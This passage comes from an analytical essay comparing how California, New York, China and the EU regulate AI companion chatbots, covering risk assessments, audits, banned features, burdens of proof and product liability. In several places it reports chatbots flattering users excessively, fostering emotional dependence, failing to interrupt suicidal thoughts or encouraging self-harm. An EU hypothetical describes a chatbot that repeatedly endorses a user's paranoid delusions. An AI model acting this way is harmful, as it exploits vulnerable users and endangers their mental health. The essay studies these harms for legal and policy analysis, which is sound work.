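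The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued that at least two teenagers had died by suicide in connection with AI companions. It said its research had found that companion chatbots promoted eating disorders and self-harm and failed to interrupt suicidal thoughts. Industry groups such as TechNet replied that the bill's terms were vague and would cut students off from useful learning tools. Newsom called the chatbots' behaviors "abhorrent" but vetoed the bill because he thought it might become "a total ban" on minors' use of these chatbots.

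Newsom's concern seems justified, because the bill's standard was whether a chatbot was capable of harmful behavior, regardless of how often it occurred. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in ten million conversations would still be capable of it, and a developer that tested thoroughly would be the most likely to foresee it. Supporters could answer that a court would read "foreseeably" to exclude freak cases, but companies would have had to guess which cases those were. A limit on how often a chatbot fails a specified test would have been easier to meet and to enforce.

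### Disclosures and a suicide protocol

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

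None of this requires a company to find out whether its chatbot harms anyone. An earlier draft included outside audits, but lawmakers replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that many users were suicidal or that the chatbot was good at noticing them, so the reports will provide little evidence about harm.

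TechNet later opposed SB 1119, arguing that there was no empirical record yet of whether SB 243 worked. That was true, but waiting for SB 243's reports would not have helped much.

### How companies influenced SB 1119

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children's chatbots that included age checks, risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes." The sponsors put the measure on hold, and lawmakers built on its framework in SB 1119. They named the bill Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI.

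A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the late June version of the bill, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, unless lawmakers changed it. Several provisions the coalition disliked are missing from the final law, including yearly risk assessments, punitive damages and audit rules written by the attorney general. Child advocates also got some of what they wanted, including measures against chatbots that express romantic interest in a child. The bill's authors say in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that they negotiated with stakeholders for months, but the changes do not show who persuaded whom.

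OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The company said it supported identifying and addressing risks before release and undergoing independent audits. It had practical reasons to prefer this law to AB 1064, since it could comply without proving that ChatGPT would never say something dangerous to a child.

### What a company must assess

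Most of SB 1119's duties begin on July 1, 2027. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A company can avoid most of the duties by identifying and excluding minors. For some companies that will be the cheapest option, and it would cause the loss of access that Newsom wanted to avoid.

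The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a risk assessment before a company offers a new or substantially modified chatbot. A "substantial modification" is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance." The assessment must cover four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
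- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

The psychological category is the narrowest because the harm has to be severe. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego objected that nobody would let toymakers cause non-severe burns. The business coalition complained that children differ so much in maturity and resilience that companies could hardly apply the definition. Limiting the law to severe harm seems reasonable, since passing distress is common and hard to attribute. The "reasonable child" standard is a bigger problem, because a chatbot that is harmless to most children might be dangerous to those who are already depressed, and a company could argue that the definition leaves those children out.

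The written assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the method. The company must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and name any outside experts who helped it develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk it identified.

This gives companies a fairly light burden of production. The law does not specify how many conversations a company must test, or require it to study any children. The June version would have required companies to consider data from actual use, the likelihood of harm and differences between age groups. Those requirements would have produced more useful evidence than a list of benchmarks.

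### Audits and lawsuits

An outside auditor must check a company's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the company first offers a chatbot to the public, whichever is later. Further audits are due every two years. After the first audit, the company also needs another before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditors examine whether the company has policies for complying with the law and has followed them. They do not certify that the chatbot is safe. Newsom signed a separate law on registering AI auditors around the same time (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

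Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Character Technologies would almost certainly have qualified, despite its many underage users. An exemption based on the number of child users would have matched the risk more closely.

The attorney general receives the company's summary of each audit but must have cause to request the full report, and the company may redact trade secrets and private information from it. The public gets a shorter summary. Under the June version, the attorney general would have received every full report and could have shared them with researchers. The company does not have to send its risk assessment to anyone before launch, whereas China requires companies to file theirs.

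Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving that any child became ill. A company that negligently skipped its assessment could owe up to $500 million if a court found that 100,000 children were affected. This is the strongest part of the law because it penalizes a company for failing to look for harm.

A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue under this law only over certain duties, such as the crisis protocol, default time limits and measures against harmful replies, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. They must prove that a violation caused actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress." Families therefore still bear the burden of persuasion on causation, as they did in the earlier lawsuits. They can also still bring the kinds of claims made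 in those lawsuits.

The law will probably give families better evidence. If a company has warned a parent about an imminent threat of suicide, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

### No required level of safety

SB 1119 does not require approval or set a maximum level of risk. A version from the summer of 2026 would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor," but lawmakers deleted that duty before the final vote.

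The deletion matters most when a company has done all its paperwork and the chatbot is still dangerous. Under the deleted duty, a prosecutor could have argued that the remaining risk was unreasonable, but would still have had to prove it, so the duty would not have shifted the burden of persuasion. It would have given the company a reason to look for risks it had not already found. Under the final law, the company must reduce only the risks that its own assessment identifies, so a weak assessment leaves it with fewer risks to reduce than a thorough one. Negligence law and product liability still discourage weak assessments to some extent.

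Suppose a company wants to make its chatbot warmer in 2030, after its first audit:

1. It decides whether the update is a substantial modification. Warmth could materially change the chatbot's performance, but the company might argue that only the tone has changed. If it concludes that the update is minor, it does no assessment and does not have to tell anyone.
2. If it decides the update is substantial, it tests it. In 1,000 simulated conversations with teenagers, the share with excessive flattery rises from 8% to 11%. Harmful replies about suicide do not increase.
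3. It decides whether this creates a foreseeable risk of severe psychological harm. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots made adults more attached but had no detectable effect on their emotional health over four weeks. The company could cite that trial and conclude that the risk has not increased, although the trial included no children.
4. If it does find an increased risk of dependence, it must reduce the risk, perhaps by retraining the chatbot to flatter less. It also needs an outside audit before release.
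5. It releases the update without asking the state. If a 15-year-old later becomes severely dependent, the family must show that the company broke one of the duties they can sue over and that this caused the dependence.

The limited evidence favors the company at the third step, and the company also avoids paying for an early audit if it finds no increase. A prosecutor could later challenge a careless assessment, but would first have to learn of it. The law would work better if it required an audit whenever certain measurements, such as the rate of flattery, rose by a fixed amount.

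Some of SB 1119's rules don't depend on the assessment. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things to a child, including using disproportionate flattery and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The flattery in this example might therefore break the law even if the company's assessment found no risk. By default, a child can also chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

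### New York's banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, present personal opinions or flatter the user. It also may not encourage secrecy or facilitate self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. An earlier version let individuals sue (BillTrack50,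 2026), but the final version provides only for suits by the attorney general.

The attorney general has to prove that a chatbot had a banned feature, but not that it harmed anyone. Speed limits work the same way, since a driver can get a fine without causing an accident. This approach avoids having to prove what caused one child's depression. But the legislature has to be right about each feature in advance, because a company cannot escape the ban by showing that its version is harmless.

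Some of the bans are much easier to justify than others. Few people would defend a chatbot that facilitates a child's self-harm. There is also some evidence that sycophancy is harmful, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that it made adults less satisfied with their real social lives. But a chatbot that played Abraham Lincoln for a history assignment would seem to break the rule against portraying a human character, and nobody has shown that this harms children.

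One of New York's bans could make chatbots less safe. It prohibits them from using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. The text has no exception for safety, so a chatbot apparently could not take into account that a child had mentioned suicide the day before. California also limits memory by default, but allows a chatbot to use information that is necessary for the child's safety. OpenAI has a commercial interest in memory, but it argued plausibly in its letter that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns.

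The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the law would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. That probably overstates the effect of the final law, since a company can offer minors a plainer chatbot. But the exemption for research and technical help covers only chatbots that cannot discuss anything else, which excludes general-purpose ones. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. A company unsure what counts as flattery may make its chatbot colder than the law requires, or exclude minors.

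### Who counts as a child

Both states also put the burden on companies when a user's age is unknown. In California, a company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. In New York, a company may offer the features banned for minors only after confirming through an approved method that the user is an adult. A company could not satisfy either state's rules by relying only on a user's claim to be 18.

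Eichen and Leong explain that in many other states, the protections for minors apply only once a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. A company in those states may be better off not checking users' ages. Colorado's 2026 law is closer to California's, because it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. New York also has an earlier law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind people that they are not talking to a human.

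The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the industry "killed or gutted chatbot safety bills in state after state" that year. Its press release is partisan, and bills can fail for reasons other than lobbying. OpenAI's role in California shows that companies also try to influence the bills they expect to pass.

### Can a state require a risk report?

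The First Amendment may limit how far a state can go in making companies produce evidence. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online businesses to write a report, before offering a service, on the risks it posed to children. The report had to consider whether children might see harmful content, and the business had to plan how to reduce the risks.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the report requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions on a controversial question and recruiting them to judge which content was bad for children. It thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters. A few weeks later, in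 *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech.

SB 1119's assessments look similar to the design code's, since a company must again describe in writing how its product might harm children and then reduce the danger. But the company assesses its own chatbot's replies instead of other people's posts, and much of the assessment consists of test results. Unlike under the design code, it does not have to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. These differences make SB 1119 easier to defend, but a court could still object that the state is pressuring companies to change what their chatbots write.

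That objection depends partly on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection think a state can restrict AI that is "operating on its own." They rely partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that First Amendment protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes a choice. They also write that the judge in the Character.AI case rejected the company's First Amendment defense, but this overstates her preliminary ruling.

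New York's law is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it bans outputs based on what they express, including opinions. If a court treated those outputs as protected speech, the state would probably have to justify each ban with evidence of harm, and inconclusive evidence would count against it, as in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the case on violent video games. New York might therefore have to prove harm once to defend the law, even though it does not have to do so in each case against a company. Three-week trials on adults might not be enough. The state would find it easier to defend restrictions on sexual material, since the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

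### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end the dispute by passing a law that overrides, or "preempts," the states' rules. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order exempted child-safety laws from the proposed federal law, which suggests that rules for children are politically harder to attack than rules for AI in general. But it did not exempt them from the lawsuits, so the Justice Department could still challenge California's or New York's law.

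## China's safety assessment before launch

China requires companies to file evidence with a regulator when they launch a companion chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect on July 15 and cover adults as well as children.

### Which chatbots count

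*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles of China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services. The Measures apply to AI services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, and education and research tools, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

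That condition matters because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said the test is whether the emotional interaction continues over time, according to *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Chinese newspaper investigation by 南都N视频. Zhang added that a work tool would break the rules if it quietly gained an emotional memory and became a companion.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan describe a more precise test that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft technical standards, proposed for the draft rules. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a "structured empathetic style." Many ordinary chatbots might meet that test whenever a user sounds sad. The final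 text contains nothing as specific. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 郭 (2026) reported that when the Measures took effect, an official at a national standards institute said drafting supporting standards was among the next steps.

### The assessment, step by step

A company must assess its service if any of these apply:

- It launches a human-like interaction service or adds such features to an existing one.
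- New technology or a new application significantly changes the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may pose a risk to national security, the public interest or similar interests.
- A national or provincial regulator requires an assessment.

Even a tiny startup therefore needs an assessment at launch. But a small app already running on July 15 might not need one until it changes or grows, which would give it the kind of advantage older chemicals have long had.

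The second trigger resembles California's rule on substantial modifications but applies only when a company uses new technology. A company could argue that retuning a model, as OpenAI did in its sycophantic update of April 2025, involves no new technology. The Measures also do not define a significant change.

For a new companion app, the process works like this:

1. The company assesses its own service. It must cover its safety measures, its handling of training data, its response to users in crisis, and its protections for children and older people. It must also cover the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, how it handles complaints, and whether it has fixed serious safety problems.
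2. It sends the report to the internet regulator in its province, which shares it with other agencies.
3. It files information about its algorithm under separate rules from 2022.
4. An app store checks the assessment and the filing before listing the app. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it.
5. The provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper once a year. If a company has not done its assessment properly, the regulator must order it to do another, and may inspect its premises.

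Some of this evidence cannot exist before launch, because a new app has no users and so no ages, hours of use or complaints to report. The first report can mostly only describe safeguards. Later reports could contain more, but nothing on the list requires a company to measure whether users become more depressed or suicidal. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category either. It would show up mainly through usage time.

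### Filing without a pass mark

The company must assess its own chatbot and file a report, but the Measures do not require the regulator to approve the report before launch, and they set no waiting period. The company therefore carries the burden of production but does not formally have to persuade anyone that its chatbot is safe, so it can launch even if the evidence on psychological harm is inconclusive.

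The app-store check makes the filing harder to skip, much as the EU's "no data, no market" rule does for chemicals. But a store can check that an assessment exists more easily than it can judge the assessment's quality. A chatbot available only through a website might avoid the check.

Some products may face a tougher review under ethics rules from March 2026. The rules require experts to review certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). A company can skip the expert review if it has already registered under other AI rules and that process included an ethics review.

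The Measures also lack a measurable standard of safety. A company must be able to warn users about overdependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health, but the Measures set no maximum rate of dangerous replies or dependent users. Zhang told 南都N視頻 that nobody has quantified when a chatbot "induces addiction" or when a user's emotions require human intervention.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) propose a separate risk test before launch. They also want the current special protections, which cover the young and the old, to take account of users' mental condition. That would fill a serious gap, since a depressed 30-year-old may be in more danger than people in either group.

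After a company files its report, the regulator can still summon its managers, demand changes and, in serious cases, order the service to close. A company that cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator may act as if it had the burden of persuasion, or drop the product.

### What the rules prohibit

Companies may not offer virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like services. As with New York's banned features, a regulator does not have to show that a minor became ill.

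The ban on inducing dependence also protects adults, but it is harder to apply. It covers excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. If a violation requires all three, the regulator would have to show that the chatbot affected someone's life outside the app. A separate article prohibits companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. The regulator could use internal documents to prove such a goal without measuring harm.

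Companies must also remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them. They rise to between $15,000 and $30,000 if a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences, so the highest fines require proof of harm. These amounts apply where no other law sets a penalty. A large company has much more to fear from an order to close its service. The Measures themselves do not give injured users a right to sue.

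### From the draft to the final text

The regulator published a draft on December 27, 2025. The table compares it with the final text. Details of the draft come from Singer and Sheehan, CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, and a law-firm commentary by 贾 and 龙 (2026), *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any "emotional interaction" | Only continuing emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
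| Risks that trigger an assessment | Included risks to individuals' rights, and inadequate safety measures | Names only national security and the public interest, followed by "etc." |
| Serious hazards | Company reports them to the authorities | Company acts on them and keeps records |
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | Company gives help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
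| Training on users' chats | Needs each user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, even with consent |

Regulators relaxed most of these rules but tightened the one on minors' virtual relationships. Some of the changes seem sensible. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The changes in the second and third rows are harder to defend because they reduce the flow of evidence about harm to individuals. A company that finds its chatbot is making some users suicidal must now act, but the Measures do not expressly require it to tell the regulator.

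### The closures of July 2026

The largest platforms responded by removing AI personas while keeping their general-purpose assistants online. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped its personas on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed theirs on July 15, after less than two weeks' notice. Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at about 345 million and Qwen's at 166 million, though only some of them used personas.

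The Measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but adults lost theirs too. Zhang thinks the platforms had too many user-made personas to check one by one, so closing the whole feature was safer. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, made a similar point to 南都N视频 and noted that a campaign by Shanghai's regulator had already removed 14,000 personas for violations. At least some of these closures were probably false refusals, since platforms could remove a particular adult's companion without anyone having to show that it was doing harm.

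Some users were distraught. Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Another woman, Yang Shuming, had built a persona with the voice and memories of her boyfriend, who had died in a car accident in June. The closure notice came four days after she finished it, and she told 中国新闻周刊 that it felt like losing him again (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026). Just Security reported that some parents were relieved. As with the retirement of GPT-4o, this early grief does not establish lasting harm.

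Many users moved to other apps. Doubao gave people three months to transfer their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, and operators of other chatbots reported an influx of users and began checking identities, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification. The closures could increase the risk to people who move from large platforms to smaller apps with weaker safeguards.

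Regulators have also acted against smaller apps. Officials in Hangzhou had EchoMe withdrawn in May after reporters found sexual content and a youth mode that users could skip. It was still unavailable in late July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service to make changes. But a third app still offered sexually suggestive characters after July 15, even though it had added identity checks.

On July 20 the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, with indecent AI characters among its first targets (彭, 2026, *AI伴侣乱象调查续*). In September it described the second phase of a separate campaign against AI misuse, which focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors (中国网信网, 2026, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*). Neither list of priorities mentions emotional dependence among adults. Dependence is harder for an inspector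 to recognize than a sexual character because it takes months to develop and has no agreed threshold.

### Political content and missing results

The assessment also serves political purposes. The Measures prohibit content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism," the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. They also require training data to fit "core socialist values," and the assessment must cover training data, so a filed report is partly evidence of compliance with censorship.

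The political rules also have better tests. Singer and Sheehan explain that within months of China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, a standards committee set out how companies should test training data and outputs for illegal content. Dependence has no comparable test yet, so a company can prepare much more thoroughly for questions about politics than about its users' mental health.

The Measures do not require anyone to publish the assessments, and no count of them appears to be public. Outsiders also cannot tell how often regulators objected or whether any company tested its chatbot on people. Making companies produce evidence is much less useful when researchers cannot check the reports and other companies cannot learn from them.

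There also seem to be no published data on whether the rules have improved mental health. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. That is a reason for concern, but the survey cannot show that chatbots caused this preference.

The closures could have provided much better evidence. ByteDance could have removed personas for a random tenth of adult users a month before the rest, then compared the two groups' loneliness, sleep and suicidal messages. This would have measured only short-term effects, but it would have included the users whom chatbot trials tend to miss. The Measures did not require ByteDance or the regulator to run such a study.

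## The EU's presumptions for people who are injured

The EU lets companies sell most chatbots without approval, but it is about to make those companies easier to sue. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. The injured person must still prove the case, but in some situations a court must presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

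The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Liability is strict, but only for defective products.

### Which chatbots and injuries count

The directive covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud and products that people use for free. A company cannot escape liability through its terms of use.

Information does not count as a product, though, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's replies are information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not liable under the old law for wrong health advice in an article. The judge in the Character.AI case drew a similar line between the app and the ideas expressed in it. The argument looks weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the EU names AI systems as products in the new directive's preamble. The EU also states there that a maker should be liable if it designs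 a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. But no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

Injuries include "medically recognised damage to psychological health." According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, members of the Parliament wanted a court-ordered medical expert to confirm such damage, but the final text does not require this. Psychosis would clearly qualify, and a few days of grief over a retired model would not. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to classify because it has no diagnosis of its own.

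Chatbots already on the market stay under the old law unless their makers substantially modify them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that an update can bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A developer whose initial assessment predicted frequent retuning could therefore argue that an update that makes a chatbot more sycophantic is not substantial, so the old law still applies.

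### What a claimant must prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a safer version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a company can fix its chatbot without conceding liability.

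Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The maker may have to compile scattered records into a new document that people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The maker can also ask for the claimant's evidence, which in a chatbot case could include psychiatric records.

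This gives the maker a burden of production, but only for evidence it already has. If a developer never compared the mental health of people using two versions of its AI system, it has no comparison to disclose, and the directive doesn't require it to run one.

The claimant can also rely on five presumptions, all of them rebuttable.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
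| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

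The third presumption applies more easily to an exploding glass bottle than to a chatbot that flatters someone for months. The last presumption is probably the most useful in chatbot cases. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the link between a medicine and an illness as an example of complex causation. Claimants must give reasons why their difficulties are excessive, but they do not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

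European courts had already begun to relax the rules of proof. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes a 2017 ruling in which the EU's highest court allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

### Defenses and updates

A maker can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it cannot strengthen this defense by ignoring research.

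For most products, the relevant knowledge is what existed when the product went on sale. But a maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can update it, and the preamble applies the test to that whole period. A chatbot developer could therefore lose the defense if the danger became discoverable after launch. The meaning of "discoverable" is less clear for small effects. A company could plausibly argue that no trial before release could have found a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning. It would have a much harder time excusing a defect that a quick sycophancy test would have revealed.

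A maker can also usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use that defense if the defect came from its own software updates or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. This exception suits chatbots because harmful updates often arrive long after launch.

A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. OpenAI argues in the Raine case that Adam broke its terms by getting around the safeguards. A European court could consider similar conduct, but it would also have to ask whether the company should have foreseen it.

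### A user with psychosis

Suppose a woman in an EU country starts using a companion chatbot that launched in February 2027. In June the company releases a friendlier update. Over the summer she becomes convinced that her employer is spying on her, and the chatbot repeatedly agrees. In September she is hospitalized with psychosis. She had depression two years earlier.

1. **Injury.** Her hospital records establish it, as they would in the United States.
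2. **Disclosure.** She submits her chat logs and a psychiatrist's opinion. The court orders the company to produce its tests of the June update and its automatic flags on her messages. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. An American plaintiff can often demand more documents, but an American judge has more discretion over the penalty for withholding them.
3. **Defect.** The tests show that the update endorsed false beliefs in 18% of simulated conversations, up from 10%. The company replies that every chatbot sometimes does this. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that one is likely. In the United States she might first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. If she sued for negligence, she would also have to prove that the company was careless.
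4. **Causation.** The company points to her earlier depression and argues that she would have become psychotic anyway. She could claim that psychosis is typical of this defect, but so far the evidence for that is mainly case reports. She would probably do better to argue that causation is excessively difficult to prove.
5. **State of knowledge.** The company says nobody could have known of the danger. It has to prove this, and psychiatrists had described such cases by 2025. In an American negligence case, she would have to prove that the company should have foreseen the risk.

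The outcome at the fourth step depends on how sure the court is. Suppose it puts the probability that the chatbot caused her psychosis at 60%. Many European courts usually require a high degree of probability, so she would lose without a presumption. With the presumption, she wins if 60% counts as "likely," because the company has not disproved causation. An American plaintiff would win on causation at 60% even without one, under the "more likely than not" standard. At 30%, she would lose in both places.

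On causation, the presumption for complex cases mainly brings Europeans closer to the ordinary American rule. It would not help people whose only evidence is a small statistical increase, like the 5,500 in the earlier example, because a 9% chance of causation is not likely.

The presumption about typical damage could have a much larger effect. If courts treated severe crises as typical damage from a sycophantic chatbot, all 5,500 people might benefit from the presumption, and the company would have to disprove causation in each case. It would often be unable to, and could end up paying for thousands of crises it did not cause. Courts should therefore want good evidence, such as randomized trials, before they call a psychiatric illness typical of a defect.

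### How the AI Act could help a claimant

Breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger a presumption of defect, so a claimant may look for a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed some of the duties it imposes.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Likely use in a chatbot case |
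|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2025 | Strong if the claimant can prove a breach |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Uncertain, because the duties on safety mainly concern large-scale risks |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to AI | August 2026 | Limited, unless not knowing contributed to the injury |
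| Duties for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | Strong for some therapy devices, little for ordinary chatbots |

Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* summarizes the two bans. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

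A chatbot that tells a lonely user it will suffer if she leaves might meet that test, but ordinary flattery probably would not. According to DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion and generally exclude AI that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

A breach of either ban should trigger the presumption, since both aim to prevent harm to people, though no court appears to have decided this. But the presumption would often be of little help to a claimant who had to prove the breach, because that requires showing manipulation, distorted behavior and likely harm, which is at least as hard as proving an ordinary defect. It would help much more if a regulator had already established the breach.

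The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is less useful to an injured person. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for "harmful manipulation," but the code defines this as influencing large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. One user's gradual slide into delusion does not fit that definition well. Breaking the code is also not in itself a breach of a mandatory rule, though the same conduct might breach the AI Act. Signing the code gives a company little protection, because the EU stated in its 2026 amendments that such codes do not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

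### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

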